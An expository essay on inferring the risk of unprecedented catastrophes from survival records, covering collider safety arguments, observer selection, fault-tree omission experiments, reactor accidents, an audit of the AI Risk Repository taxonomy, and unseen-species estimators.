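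Giddings and Mangano (2008), in *Astrophysical implications of hypothetical stable TeV-scale black holes*, work through this problem for black holes. They first give two reasons why TeV-scale black holes should vanish in about 10⁻²⁷ seconds. Stephen Hawking had shown that black holes radiate, and in quantum mechanics anything ordinary particles can form should also be able to decay into ordinary particles. They then assume that both arguments are wrong and ask what stable black holes would do.

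Most black holes made by cosmic rays would start with an electric charge, because quarks have one. A charged black hole loses energy in matter as any charged particle does. The Earth could stop one with a mass equivalent to about 7 × 10¹² electron volts, and the Sun could stop much heavier ones. Since both bodies have lasted for billions of years, charged black holes are evidently harmless.

A neutral black hole would interact only through gravity. It would hit something about once while crossing the Earth, and even the Sun would probably not stop it. Giddings and Mangano therefore considered white dwarfs, burnt-out stars that pack roughly the mass of the Sun into the volume of the Earth, and neutron stars, which are denser still. These could stop neutral black holes. The trapped black holes would then have consumed the stars, but astronomers observe white dwarfs and neutron stars that are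 more than a billion years old.

Only in theories with extra dimensions of space does gravity become unusually strong at short distances, and a black hole's growth rate depends on the distance at which this happens. If that distance is less than about 20 nanometres, a black hole trapped in the Earth would grow too slowly to matter before the Sun dies. If it is more than about 1.5 nanometres, the dense stars would not have lasted as long as they have. The two ranges cover every distance and overlap between 1.5 and 20 nanometres. Giddings and Mangano assumed the fastest possible growth in the Earth and the slowest possible growth in the stars, so the errors they could foresee would make the real overlap wider.

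*Review of Speculative "Disaster Scenarios" at RHIC*, by Robert Jaffe, Wit Busza, Jack Sandweiss and Frank Wilczek, relied mainly on theory to assess the danger from strangelets, but it also used the Moon's survival as evidence. The Moon has no atmosphere, so iron nuclei in cosmic rays strike iron nuclei in its surface directly. The lunar argument rests on the assumptions that iron collisions resemble RHIC's gold collisions and that some strangelets would slow down before lunar rock broke them apart. RHIC has since collided copper nuclei, which are close to iron in size, and according to Ellis and colleagues the results support both assumptions.

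Arnon Dar, Alvaro de Rújula and Ulrich Heinz avoided the assumption about speed by considering cosmic rays that collide with each other in open space. Magnetic fields would slow any strangelets these collisions made, and new stars would absorb them and explode, so the number of observed supernovae limits how many strangelets can exist. The argument works only if strangelets last long enough to end up in a star.

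These repairs are convincing, but they make the argument less general. Showing that white dwarfs would stop a black hole requires knowing how black holes interact with matter, and nobody can know that about a particle not yet thought of. The argument therefore doesn't cover a particle that interacts too weakly to stop in a white dwarf but strongly enough, once at rest, to destroy a planet. That combination seems unlikely, but the cosmic-ray count alone doesn't exclude it.

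### Turning survival into a number

The length of time that something has survived can be converted into a limit on the danger it faces. Suppose that a disaster has the same small chance r of happening each year. The chance of avoiding it for T years is then about

e^(−rT).

*Homo sapiens* has existed for at least 200,000 years. At a constant extinction rate of r per year, the chance of surviving that long is e^(−200,000r). If we reject any rate that makes this chance less than 5%, r can be at most 3.0/200,000, or about 1 in 67,000 a year. This limit applies to all natural causes of extinction together, whether or not anyone has listed them.

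The choice of 5% is arbitrary, and it matters.

| Lowest chance of surviving 200,000 years that we accept | Highest yearly extinction rate |
|---|---|
| 37% | 1 in 200,000 |
| 10% | 1 in 87,000 |
| 5% | 1 in 67,000 |
| 1 in a million | 1 in 14,000 |

In *An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction* (2019), Andrew Snyder-Beattie, Toby Ord and Michael Bonsall used the one-in-a-million and 10% thresholds to conclude that the natural extinction rate is almost certainly below 1 in 14,000 a year and probably below 1 in 87,000. Using the longer record of the genus *Homo* lowers the probable bound to 1 in 870,000. They stress that these bounds don't apply to dangers our ancestors didn't face, such as nuclear war.

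These figures are upper limits, and the true rate may be far lower. Kent accuses several physicists of confusing a limit with a demonstration of safety. Dar and his colleagues calculated that the chance of a strangelet disaster in ten years of running RHIC was below 2 × 10⁻⁸, and said it would therefore be safe to run RHIC for 500 million years. But that is 50 million ten-year runs, and at the limiting rate we would expect one disaster among them.

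In a note added in 2015, Kent makes a similar point about the Moon. The limits he takes from the RHIC review allow a risk large enough that the Moon would be expected to have produced about one dangerous strangelet in its history. It would then have had a 37% chance of surviving (top row of the table), so its survival is little evidence against a risk of that size.

Kent's main complaint was about the stakes. With a world population of about six billion at the time, a 2 × 10⁻⁸ risk of killing everyone amounted to 120 expected deaths. The weakest limit in the revised RHIC review, 10⁻⁵, amounted to 60,000. British rules on nuclear waste aimed to keep the yearly risk to small groups below about one in a million, and Kent reasoned that a consistent policy would cap the yearly risk to the whole world at about 10⁻¹⁵. De Rújula called it "absurd" to multiply the limit by the world's population.

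Kent's arithmetic is correct. He shows that a record of survival must be extremely long before it can, without help from theory, reassure anyone about the risk of ending the world. He doesn't claim that RHIC was dangerous, and he accepts that the true risk may be exactly zero. It is harder to say how much safety to demand, since he acknowledges that critics may find his standard impossible to meet.

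### The problem of observer selection

Our own survival may be weak evidence that planets are safe, because nobody can observe that their planet was destroyed long ago. If the average planet lasted a billion years, only about 1% would reach the Earth's present age of roughly 4.5 billion years, but anyone who investigated would be living on one of the survivors. Tegmark and Bostrom (2005), in *How Unlikely is a Doomsday Catastrophe?*, argue that many earlier safety limits had ignored this effect. They suggest that our existence doesn't seem to rule out a universe in which vacuum decay typically sterilises a neighbourhood like ours every 10,000 years.

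Not everyone would go that far. The philosopher John Leslie imagined a prisoner who faces fifty marksmen and finds that they have all missed. He couldn't have observed his own death, but he would still be right to suspect that they had missed on purpose. Snyder-Beattie and his co-authors think selection is unlikely to have distorted their limits on human extinction much. Still, a safety argument is better if it doesn't depend on this dispute.

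One way to avoid this selection effect is to look at objects whose destruction would have left us alive. Tegmark and Bostrom note that none of the planets from Mercury to Neptune has turned into a black hole or a lump of strange matter in 4.6 billion years, and that astronomers see many stars more than 10 billion years old. The dense stars that Giddings and Mangano studied are evidence of the same kind. This approach fails only for vacuum decay, because a bubble expanding at the speed of light would reach us at the same moment as any sign of it.

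For vacuum decay, Tegmark and Bostrom used the date of the Earth's formation, about 9.1 billion years after the Big Bang. If bubbles were common, most regions of space would be destroyed early, so most observers would live on planets that had formed early. Let f(t) be the rate at which habitable planets form at time t, and let τ be the average time before a bubble destroys a region. The proportion of observers who find that their planet formed at time t is then proportional to

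f(t) × e^(−t/τ).

If the average time between catastrophes in a given region, τ, were one billion years, a region would be about 60 times as likely to last until 5 billion years after the Big Bang as until 9.1 billion, when Earth formed. Earth would then be surprisingly late. Combined with estimates of how many habitable planets formed at each time, Earth's late formation rules out any τ below 1.1 billion years with 99.9% confidence, so such a catastrophe should happen to a given region no more than about once in a billion years.

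In a reply, *Planetary catastrophe risks cannot generally be inferred from the Earth's formation date*, Kent objected that the method doesn't work for most disasters. An asteroid can't destroy a planet before the planet exists. If asteroids destroy planets at a constant rate, an early planet and a late one have the same chance of surviving their first 4.6 billion years, so we can't infer the asteroid risk from the Earth's late formation. The exponential factor is justified only when the disaster would also have prevented the planet from forming, as vacuum decay would. In their extended version, Tegmark and Bostrom thank Kent and others for spotting loopholes. They use the formation date to constrain vacuum decay and rely on old planets and stars for the other disasters.

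The limit for accelerators relies on the RHIC review's claim that natural events would trigger a catastrophe at least 1,000 times as often as colliders would. If natural catastrophes happen at most once in 10⁹ years, the accelerator risk is then below 10⁻¹² a year. Kent replied that the review's most cautious assumptions support a factor of only 10, which would raise the limit to about 10⁻¹⁰. Nobody had shown that the chance of those assumptions being correct was anywhere near as small as 10⁻¹².

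### The chance that the argument is wrong

This last objection applies to any very small probability. In spoken remarks at Oxford, Michelangelo Mangano put the chance of a black-hole disaster at the LHC below 10⁻⁴⁰. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) reports this figure and says such numbers lack robustness because the estimate is much more likely to be wrong than the disaster is to happen.

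Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, express the problem as a formula. Let X be the catastrophe and A the statement that the safety argument is sound. Then

P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A).

A safety report gives only P(X | A), the chance of catastrophe *if* its argument is sound. The strangelet limit from supernovae, 2 × 10⁻⁸ over ten years, is a good case to try. Ord and colleagues count around 30 steps in the argument. If each has a 1 in 10,000 chance of containing a mistake, the chance of at least one mistake is about 0.3%. Suppose, purely for illustration, that a mistake would leave a 1 in 1,000 chance of disaster. The total is then

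(2 × 10⁻⁸ × 0.997) + (0.001 × 0.003) ≈ 3 × 10⁻⁶,

which is 150 times the published limit. Nearly all of it comes from the possibility of a mistake. Replacing 2 × 10⁻⁸ with 10⁻⁴⁰ would hardly change the answer.

Mistakes of this kind do happen. RHIC had been running for five years before Tegmark and Bostrom pointed out the problem of observer selection. In 1954 the Castle Bravo hydrogen bomb exploded with a force of 15 megatons instead of the predicted 4 to 8, because its designers had overlooked the contribution of one form of lithium. Lord Kelvin's estimate that the Earth was 20 to 40 million years old didn't allow for heat from radioactivity, which nobody had discovered. (Geologists now think that his picture of how heat moves through the Earth's interior was an even bigger error.)

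However, a mistake in an argument doesn't make its conclusion false. Correcting for observer selection didn't reveal any danger from RHIC. The formula's result depends heavily on P(X | not A), and Ord and colleagues acknowledge that we have very little idea what that value should be for the LHC.

If the chance of disaster given a mistake were only one in a billion, the second term would fall to 3 × 10⁻¹² and the published limit would dominate again. The formula identifies the source of the uncertainty but does not quantify it.

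Independent arguments for safety help because they would all have to fail at once. Giddings and Mangano in effect offer three: black holes should decay, stable ones should keep their charge and stop in the Earth or the Sun, and neutral ones would have destroyed dense stars. Kent warns that theoretical arguments and limits from observation are not fully independent, since surprising physics could undermine both. In *Problems with empirical bounds for strangelet production at RHIC*, he also recommends that a separate team look for flaws in the case for safety.

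### Conditions with no natural precedent

The method works only if the relevant conditions have already occurred, often enough and in places where a disaster would have left a trace. By 1940, uranium had lain in the ground for billions of years without exploding. A deposit in what is now Gabon had even sustained a slow chain reaction about two billion years earlier. None of this showed that a bomb was impossible, because nobody had yet separated out the rarer form of uranium and brought enough of it together in a fraction of a second.

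Matching one quantity, such as energy, is therefore not enough for a natural event to show that an experiment is safe. The asteroid that killed the dinosaurs released about 120 million megatons, six times as much as the bomb in Weaver and Wood's calculation, and the sea did not ignite. That is poor evidence about fusion, because the impact was far too cool to make nuclei fuse. Laboratories have also cooled atoms to less than a billionth of a degree above absolute zero, but the coldest known natural place, the Boomerang Nebula, is about one degree above it. Cosmic rays provide no evidence about whether anything dangerous happens in extreme cold.

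Engineered organisms and materials raise the same problem. Evolution has apparently never produced mirror-image bacteria in billions of years, so the survival of life on Earth doesn't show that they would be safe. Carroll's argument still limits which new particles and forces could be at work in such organisms and materials, but not what new arrangements of familiar particles can do.

### The Fermi paradox

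If certain conditions can be produced only by engineering, any precedent for them would have to come from another civilisation. The galaxy contains at least a hundred billion stars, many of them older than the Sun, yet astronomers have found no sign of another civilisation, a puzzle known as the Fermi paradox. Some people take this absence as weak evidence that undiscovered physics offers no easy way to produce effects on an enormous scale, because another civilisation would already have produced them where we could see.

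Tegmark and Bostrom point out that if black holes or strangelets spread from star to star more slowly than light, we would see dark spheres growing in the sky. But the absence of any sign of other civilisations is also consistent with some experiments being dangerous. In 1998 the economist Robin Hanson suggested that some obstacle, which he called the Great Filter, prevents dead matter from developing into a civilisation that spreads through space. The obstacle may be that civilisations tend to destroy themselves first, perhaps by running an experiment whose danger they didn't foresee.

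The larger problem is that nobody knows how many civilisations there have been. If N of them ran some dangerous experiment, each with an independent chance p of causing a disaster visible from Earth, the chance that we would see no disasters is (1 − p)ᴺ. If N were 1,000, any p above about 0.3% would make that chance less than 5%, so seeing no disasters would suggest that p is lower. But Anders Sandberg, Eric Drexler and Toby Ord argued in *Dissolving the Fermi Paradox* (2018) that there is a substantial chance we are alone in the observable universe. In that case N is zero, and we would see no disasters however dangerous the experiment was.

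## Experiments and audits: what lists of failures leave out

When people plan something with no natural precedent, they usually list the ways it could go wrong and then decide whether the list is long enough. Engineers often draw such a list as a fault tree, which starts from a failure, such as a reactor core melting, and branches into its possible causes, then into their causes. The failure probability engineers calculate includes only the branches somebody drew. In the 1970s three psychologists tested whether people notice when large branches are missing.

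### A car that won't start

Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein (1978), in *Fault Trees*, drew trees of four to eight branches for a failure that every driver knew, "a car fails to start". The standard tree had seven branches: the battery, the starting system, the fuel system, the ignition system, other engine problems, mischief such as vandalism, and "all other problems". The named branches listed specific faults, down to a battery slowly drained by packages on the front seat of a 1974 model.

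Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein (1980) give the task's wording in *Facts vs. Fears*. College students had to imagine 100 trips, each delayed by at least a minute because the car would not start, and divide the delays among the branches. The instructions included a warning that the main categories "probably don't cover all possibilities", which was the reason for the last branch. The full tree was shown to 93 students, while 29 saw one without the starting, ignition and mischief branches and 26 saw one without the battery, fuel and engine branches.

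Students with the full tree attributed 19.5% of the delays to the starting system, 14.4% to ignition, 5.1% to mischief and 7.8% to all other problems, for a total of 46.8%. Students who saw a tree without the first three branches should have put about 46.8% under "all other problems", but they put only 14.0% there. The psychologists repeated the experiment with professional mechanics, who averaged about 15 years of experience. Thirteen saw the full tree and 16 saw a pruned one.

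| Group | Branches removed | "All other" on the full tree | Where it should have risen to | Where it rose to | Share of the needed rise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 29 students | Starting, ignition, mischief | 7.8% | 46.8% | 14.0% | 16% |
| 26 students | Battery, fuel, other engine | 7.8% | 61.1% | 22.7% | 28% |
| 16 mechanics | Starting, ignition, mischief | 6.0% | 44.1% | 21.5% | 41% |

The rest of the missing share went to the branches still listed. Among the students, for example, the battery's share rose from 26.4% to 43.2%, although they had learned nothing new about batteries.

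Slovic and colleagues describe the mechanics as almost as insensitive to the missing branches as the students. That seems a little harsh, because with the same branches removed the mechanics made 41% of the needed adjustment and the students 16%. The groups of mechanics were small, so their exact figure means little, but the later study *Ease of Recall vs Recalled Evidence in Judgment* also found that people who knew more about the subject were less biased and still failed to adjust completely. Expert reviewers of a taxonomy should therefore do better than lay readers, but their feeling that it covers nearly everything is still poor evidence that it does.

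Pruning the tree changed how people divided the blame, and in a second study it also made them think that starting failures *of any kind* were less likely. The second result is more worrying for anyone who uses a list to estimate a total risk.

Fischhoff and colleagues also found that adding detail to the trees had only small effects, but showing one branch as two made people think it was more important. A taxonomy that splits "chemical energy" into poisons and corrosive burns might therefore lead readers to think that chemicals injure more people, even though it adds no evidence.

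The figures in the "should have risen to" column are estimates by people who saw the full tree, not counts from real cars. Mechanics with the full tree blamed the battery for 41.0% of failures and students blamed it for 26.4%, so at least one group was far from the true figure. The experiments show that people's estimates depend on how the list is laid out. They don't show whether 7.8% was a good estimate of the problems missing from the full tree, which is what a compiler would most like to know.

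### Why the missing branches have so little weight

Russo and Kolzow (1994), in *Where Is the Fault in Fault-Trees*, test three explanations. The first is availability, the tendency to judge something likely if examples come easily to mind. A student who sees no ignition branch has nothing to remind him of spark plugs. The second is ambiguity. The boundaries between branches are vague, so a student with no "starting system" branch might reasonably count a dead starter motor as a battery problem. The third is credibility. Readers may assume that whoever drew the tree included everything important. To separate these explanations, Russo and Kolzow varied how credible a cover story they told participants, and separately observed which causes people could come up with.

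The explanations call for different remedies. If the cause is availability, reviewers should list the dangers they can think of before they look at the official list. If it is ambiguity, the compiler needs tighter definitions, and the students neglected less than it appeared because they had read the battery branch more broadly than intended. If people trust the list too much, a taxonomy with a famous institution's name on it could mislead them more than an amateur's.

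Amos Tversky and Derek Koehler proposed a more general account in *Support Theory* (1994). Its main idea is that people assign probabilities to *descriptions* of events and not to the events themselves. Each description A has some amount of support, s(A), which is roughly how strong the evidence for it seems. The judged probability that A is true rather than B is

s(A) / (s(A) + s(B)).

If A consists of two possibilities, A₁ and A₂, then a person's support for the general description is usually less than the total for the parts:

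s(A) ≤ s(A₁) + s(A₂).

Suppose one cause has a support of 4 and three others have 2 each. When all four are listed, the first gets 4/10, or 40%, and the others get 60% between them. If somebody replaces the three with "all other causes", and that phrase has a support of only 3, the first rises to 4/7, or 57%, and the others fall to 43%, although nothing about them has changed.

Doctors behave much as the theory predicts. In *Probability Judgment in Medicine*, Redelmeier, Koehler and colleagues (1995) gave 59 hospital doctors at Stanford the case of a 22-year-old woman with pain in the lower right of her abdomen. Half of them judged the chances of gastroenteritis, ectopic pregnancy and "none of the above". The other half had a longer list that also named appendicitis, a kidney infection and pelvic inflammatory disease. Presumably all the doctors already knew of appendicitis, whichever list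 they had. On the short list, "none of the above" received 50% on average. On the long list, the three added diagnoses and "none of the above" together received 69%, while gastroenteritis fell from 31% to 16%.

Forgetting can't be the whole explanation. In another experiment, 52 doctors in Tel Aviv read about a man who had just had a heart attack, and each estimated the probability of one of four outcomes: that he would die in hospital, die later but within a year, live between one and ten years, or live longer than that. The four average probabilities should have added up to 100%, but they came to 164%. The doctors already knew that a patient might live for eight years, yet naming an outcome still made it seem likelier. This suggests that brainstorming before reading a list would only partly solve the problem.

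The effect disappeared when there were only two possibilities. One group of medical students judged a patient's chance of surviving his hospital stay at 78%, and a separate group judged the same patient's chance of dying there at 21%. The two descriptions were about equally specific. A taxonomy with many named cells and one "everything else" cell is far less balanced.

Redelmeier and colleagues recommend breaking up broad categories and comparing possibilities that are equally specific. This works for known diagnoses such as appendicitis, but not for undiscovered physical mechanisms, because nobody can break "something unforeseen" into named mechanisms. Someone compiling a taxonomy can still use the recommendation to look for forgotten combinations of known mechanisms.

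These experiments are a good reason to distrust a low estimate for unlisted possibilities, but they don't provide a general factor for correcting it. The students' estimates for the two pruned trees were too low by factors of 3.3 and 2.7, the mechanics' by 2.1 and the doctors' by 1.4. Each factor depends on how much the experimenters took out. If nothing is missing from a list, the right probability for "everything else" is zero, and multiplying a positive estimate by any of these factors would make it worse.

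### What the reactor studies missed

Audits avoid this problem by comparing a list with what later happened, or with a list someone else made. Nuclear power is a good first case because engineers published their estimates early and critics examined them closely.

In 1975 the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission published the Reactor Safety Study, which used fault trees to estimate the chance of serious accidents at commercial reactors. It put the chance of a core melting at about 1 in 20,000 per reactor per year. Three years later a review group led by the physicist Harold Lewis praised the method but said it was "certain that the error bands are understated", though it could not say by how much. Slovic and colleagues suggest that one reason is that the study set its bounds with a procedure known to produce overconfidence. When people choose limits that should contain the true value 98% of the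 time, the value falls outside them in 20% to 50% of cases.

Wider error bands would not have fixed an omission, though, because they describe only how uncertain engineers are about the accidents on the fault tree. The Lewis group addressed omissions separately. It thought a fault tree could not, even in principle, be complete in the mathematical sense, and held that analysts should try to show with reasonable assurance that they have left out only small contributions. This standard is sensible, but it is hard to see how anyone could meet it for contributions they haven't thought of without evidence from outside the tree.

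In March 1975, seven months before the NRC published the final version of the study, a worker at the Browns Ferry plant in Alabama set some insulation alight while checking for air leaks with a candle. The reactor had five emergency cooling systems, but their electrical cables ran close together, so the fire damaged all five in what engineers call a common-mode failure.

An invented example shows why such an omission can matter so much. Suppose that each of five systems fails on 1 in 100 of the occasions when it is needed. If the failures are independent, all five fail together on 1 occasion in 10 billion. Now suppose that on 1 occasion in 10,000 a fire disables all of them. The chance of losing every system is then about 1 in 10,000, which is a million times higher. An engineer who correctly listed every component, and fire as well, could still underestimate the risk by a factor of a million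 because he did not know where the cables ran.

The Three Mile Island accident in Pennsylvania happened in March 1979, a few months after the Lewis review. A relief valve stuck open and the reactor lost cooling water. The operators misread their instruments, thought there was too much water in the system, and cut back the emergency supply. About half of the core melted. By then, American commercial reactors had run for a total of roughly 400 reactor-years. At a rate of 1 in 20,000 per reactor-year, the chance of a core melting in that time was about 2%.

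A single event with an estimated probability of 2% doesn't refute the estimate. Even if the estimate was wrong, the engineers may have listed the right accidents and misjudged how often they would happen. One has to look at the sequence of events to tell whether the list was incomplete. The Reactor Safety Study had identified small leaks and human error as major contributors to the risk, and both played a part in this accident. But analysts of the time mostly modelled operators who failed to act, and paid much less attention to operators who confidently took the wrong action, as these did.

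Slovic and colleagues use both accidents in a table of ways experts overlook or misjudge dangers. It includes the following examples, none of which required an unknown physical process. The designers of the DC-10 airliner did not realise that a sudden loss of pressure in the cargo hold would destroy vital controls. Farmers were using DDT widely before scientists had considered its side effects. Experts had long known about accidents to coal miners, but were slow to discover what acid rain did to ecosystems. Levees made people feel safe enough to build on flood plains, so floods, though rarer, did more damage.

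The psychologists chose these cases to illustrate overconfidence, so the cases are not a random sample, and neither are historical examples such as X-rays and prions. They still show the same pattern. In engineering, the list usually lacks a connection between familiar things, and an inventory of energies like Gibson's would not have helped anyone find it.

The NRC's current guidance on risk analysis has a separate category for completeness uncertainty, which is the uncertainty due to what an analysis left out. It distinguishes contributors to risk that analysts know about but have not modeled from those that nobody knows about. Analysts can often show that a known omission is small, for example by calculating its effect under pessimistic assumptions. They cannot do this for unknown contributors, so the regulator relies on safety margins and several independent layers of protection instead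 of a numerical estimate.

### Comparing one list with another

Accidents are a slow and harmful way to check a list. A quicker way is to repeat the same task with a different team or method and compare the lists. Henry Potts and colleagues did this in 2014 at a clinic for patients taking drugs that prevent blood clots. They ran two workshops, each using a different standard method for predicting what might go wrong. One workshop listed 61 hazards and the other 72, and fewer than half of the hazards on each list appeared on the other. The lists also overlapped little with the problems that the clinic had found through earlier investigations and interviews with staff.

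This was one clinic, and two lists can agree more than their wording suggests. Even so, someone who attended only one workshop could easily have thought that a list of 61 hazards was thorough. Statisticians can also use the overlap between the lists to estimate roughly how many hazards both workshops missed.

In *The AI Risk Repository*, Slattery, Saeri and colleagues (2026) extracted 1,725 risks from 74 documents that classify the risks of artificial intelligence. They put the risks in a public database, which they continue to update, and sorted them into seven domains and 24 subdomains, such as unfair discrimination, fraud, and loss of human agency.

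The average document covered 8 of the 24 subdomains. The narrowest covered one and the widest covered 20, so no document included everything found in the others. Only two of the 74 documents covered the welfare of AI systems, and 7% covered risks from interactions between AI systems.

Some of these gaps are harmless, because a document about language models doesn't have to cover everything. The 24 subdomains are only the ones that somebody had already written down. If there are others of similar breadth, the average document covers less than a third of the true total, and we can't tell from the database how much less.

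Later versions of the repository give a rough test of whether the list of categories is still growing. The first version, in August 2024, drew 777 risks from 43 documents and sorted them into 23 subdomains. By March 2026, the repository covered 31 more documents and more than twice as many risks, but it had gained only one subdomain, for multi-agent risks. This looks encouraging, because one might expect more new subdomains if the field were full of unlisted kinds of risk.

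A less encouraging explanation is that people who write about AI risk read each other's work, so 31 more documents amount to far fewer than 31 independent searches. The method also favours existing categories. Slattery and colleagues used "best fit" synthesis, which means they started from an existing taxonomy, tried to code the data with it, and changed it until it covered everything relevant. A coder who meets something slightly new has to decide whether it is a new kind of risk or an unusual case of an old one, and the second choice is easier because it leaves the taxonomy unchanged.

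The researchers wanted broad classifications, so they excluded documents about a single category of risk. This was reasonable for their purpose and kept the search manageable. But a newly recognised danger is likely to appear first in a paper about that danger alone, and it would then enter the repository only after somebody had included it in a broader framework. The researchers registered their protocol in advance and disclose that they added this rule afterwards. They also used machine learning to decide when further screening was unlikely to find much, which left 9,343 of the 17,288 records unread.

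The repository's other classification sorts risks by cause: whether a human or an AI system is responsible, whether the outcome was intended, and whether it occurs before or after deployment. Each question has an "other" option, and 21% of the coded risks were marked "other" on the question of who is responsible. These include risks caused by people and AI systems together and risks whose source was ambiguous or not stated. Unlike the International Classification of Diseases, the repository doesn't separate these two groups, so the 21% is weak evidence that a category of cause is missing.

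Neither classification sorts risks by physical process. If somebody used AI to design a weapon based on an undiscovered principle, the case would fit into the subdomain for cyberattacks, weapons and mass harm. A document could therefore score perfectly on this audit and still omit any number of mechanisms. Slattery and colleagues also suggest that organisations use the 24 subdomains as a checklist in design reviews. This would probably improve on the average document, which covers eight. But a reviewer who has ticked all 24 boxes, like the student with the pruned tree, may feel that little is left to worry about.

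### When a case refutes a list

An audit can count against a taxonomy only if some possible case would not fit the taxonomy. Such a case is a misfit, and one clear misfit refutes a claim that the named cells cover everything.

Slovic and colleagues reproduce a 1974 fault tree showing how radioactive waste buried in a salt deposit might escape. A meteorite, a nuclear weapon or a volcano could release it directly. Otherwise, groundwater would have to carry it out, and faulting, erosion, accidental drilling or a badly sealed mine shaft could let the water in. The tree also lists the sudden release of stored radiation energy, which builds up in salt crystals when radiation damages them.

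In February 2014 radioactive material did escape from a salt deposit, at the Waste Isolation Pilot Plant in New Mexico, which stores waste from the American nuclear weapons programme about 650 metres underground. Workers at Los Alamos had packed one drum with wheat-based cat litter as an absorbent, and the litter reacted with nitrate salts in the waste. The drum heated up and burst, and ventilation air carried small amounts of plutonium and americium to the surface. The tree has no branch for a chemical reaction inside a drum, and no groundwater was involved.

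One could defend the tree by saying that the drum's stored energy was suddenly released, so the accident belongs under "sudden release of stored radiation energy" without the word "radiation". Widening the entry this way saves the claim that the list was complete, but the wider entry would also include dynamite, and nobody who had read the original entry would have thought of checking the cat litter.

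He could also say that the tree describes a mine after workers have filled and sealed it, whereas this one was still in use. That is a much better reply if the limit was stated before the accident, because a case outside a list's stated domain doesn't count against the list. But if the defender introduces the limit only after hearing about the drum, he is doing the same thing as before, except that he narrows the claim instead of widening a cell.

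The compiler could instead accept that the case doesn't fit and add a branch. He should normally do this, and it makes the tree more useful. It also means admitting that the earlier version was incomplete, and that adding the branch is no evidence that the new version is complete.

Widening a category is sometimes reasonable, such as putting frostbite with burns under thermal energy. A fair test is whether people can still use the wider category to predict harm. They can predict from "transfer of heat in either direction" that very cold metal will injure skin, but they can predict almost nothing from "stored energy" because nearly everything contains some.

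Anyone who already knows a case can usually find a wording that fits it, so compilers have to fix their coding rules in advance. They should define each cell, state which conditions the list covers, decide how to treat borderline cases, and allow coders to answer that a case fits nowhere. Then they should freeze the list and apply it to cases they didn't use to make it, preferably ones that happen afterwards. If they change a definition, they have a new list, and earlier successes don't count in its favour.

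Slattery and colleagues modified the AI Risk Repository's taxonomy until it could code all the relevant risks they had collected, so it is exhaustive, or nearly so, relative to that record. They coded 87% of the extracted risks by domain and set aside the rest because those entries gave too little detail or did not meet the definition of a risk. The repository was not built to test whether the taxonomy also covers risks outside the record. A stricter test would be to freeze the 24 subdomains and have outside coders use them to classify new risks. Slattery and colleagues acknowledge that they haven't yet tested whether independent users can do this reliably.

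Outside coders would have to agree about the misfits in particular, and ordinary agreement rates can be misleading here. Suppose that two coders each say that 95% of cases fit. If they answered at random in those proportions, they would still agree on

0.95² + 0.05² = 90.5%

of the cases. Cohen's kappa, a standard measure of agreement, gives the share of the remaining 9.5% that coders achieve beyond chance. If they actually agreed on 92% of cases, kappa would be (0.92 − 0.905)/(1 − 0.905), or about 0.16, which is poor. They would hardly agree at all about which cases the list had failed to cover, although a report could truthfully give their agreement as 92%.

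Fixed rules also can't help coders notice what they have no means of detecting. Two coders applying the most careful rules available in 1556 to the miners of the Ore Mountains would both have entered corrosive dust, agreeing perfectly and recording no misfits.

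## Sampling statistics: inferring unseen categories from recorded ones

Someone compiling a list of categories can get some warning that it is incomplete, even when every recorded case fits it. If several categories have appeared only once, there are probably others that have not appeared yet. Statisticians call this the unseen species problem because it arose from counting butterfly species.

In the early 1940s, the naturalist Alexander Corbet returned from two years of trapping in Malaya, where he had caught 118 species once, 74 twice, 44 three times, and so on. He asked the statistician R. A. Fisher how many new species another two years of trapping would bring. *Estimating the number of unseen species* (Orlitsky, Suresh and Wu, 2015) gives the answer using a formula that Good and Toulmin published in 1956: 118 − 74 + 44 − 24 + … − 12 + 6 = 75.

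*The Unseen Species Problem Revisited* (Eriksson, 2026) separates two questions that people often confuse: "how much could one discover?" and "how much will we discover?" Corbet asked the second, but anyone who calls a taxonomy complete is answering the first, which is much harder.

### The chance that the next case is new

In an invented example, a safety inspector records 200 accidents, which fall into 12 categories. Four categories contain one accident each and two contain two each. The other six contain the remaining 192.

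The missing mass is the probability that the next accident belongs to a category he has not yet seen. The usual estimate, named after I. J. Good and Alan Turing, is the number of categories seen once divided by the number of cases:

4/200 = 2%.

If we set aside one of the 200 reports at random, its category is absent from the other 199 only if it is one of the four single cases. The chance of that is 4 in 200. The next accident is in nearly the same position as that report, so the chance that its category is new is also about 4 in 200.

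The estimate is rough, because another 200 accidents at the same workplaces might easily have produced two single cases or seven, which would give 1% or 3.5%. It also depends on how finely the inspector divides his cases. If he merges the four single cases into "other machinery accidents", the estimate drops to zero, though the risk is unchanged, and if he gives every accident its own category, it rises to 100%. The estimate therefore means little unless he decided how finely to divide the cases before he started counting.

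*On the Impossibility of Learning the Missing Mass* (Mossel and Ohannessian, 2015) proves that no method can reliably estimate the missing mass, the total probability of unseen categories, to within a given percentage of its true value for every possible distribution. This is a particular problem for rare dangers. An error of one percentage point may not matter much if the true value is 2%, but it would hide the difference between one in a thousand and one in a million, which is important when the danger is a catastrophe.

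### How many categories are missing

A missing mass of 2% could belong to one unseen category or to a hundred. To estimate the number, researchers most often use a formula that Anne Chao published in 1984. If n is the number of categories seen, n₁ the number seen once and n₂ the number seen twice, the estimated total is

n + n₁²/(2n₂) = 12 + 4²/(2 × 2) = 16.

So at least four categories seem to be missing. The formula is easiest to understand if all c categories are equally common and each produces λ accidents on average in a sample of this size. The expected numbers of categories with zero, one and two accidents are then

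ce^(−λ), cλe^(−λ) and cλ²e^(−λ)/2.

The inspector can therefore estimate the number of categories he has not seen by squaring the number he has seen once and dividing by twice the number he has seen twice. If some categories are rarer than others, this estimate is too low, because very rare categories add a lot to the number unseen and little to the numbers seen once or twice. So 16 is a lower bound, but it is estimated from a sample, and chance could still push it above the true number.

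Mao and Lindsay (2007), in *Estimating the number of classes*, apply several formulas of this kind to two data sets. In the first, from a cholera epidemic in an Indian village, 55 households had at least one case, and estimates of the total number infected ranged from 82 to 88. The second was a sample of 2,586 gene fragments from 1,825 genes, some of which were far more active than others. Chao's formula gives a total of about 5,900 genes, but the other estimates included 4,100, 10,000 and a negative number.

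Accidents are probably more like the genes, since falls injure people often and lightning rarely does. According to *Better lower bounds for missing species* (2016), Chao's formula severely underestimates the total in very uneven populations like this one.

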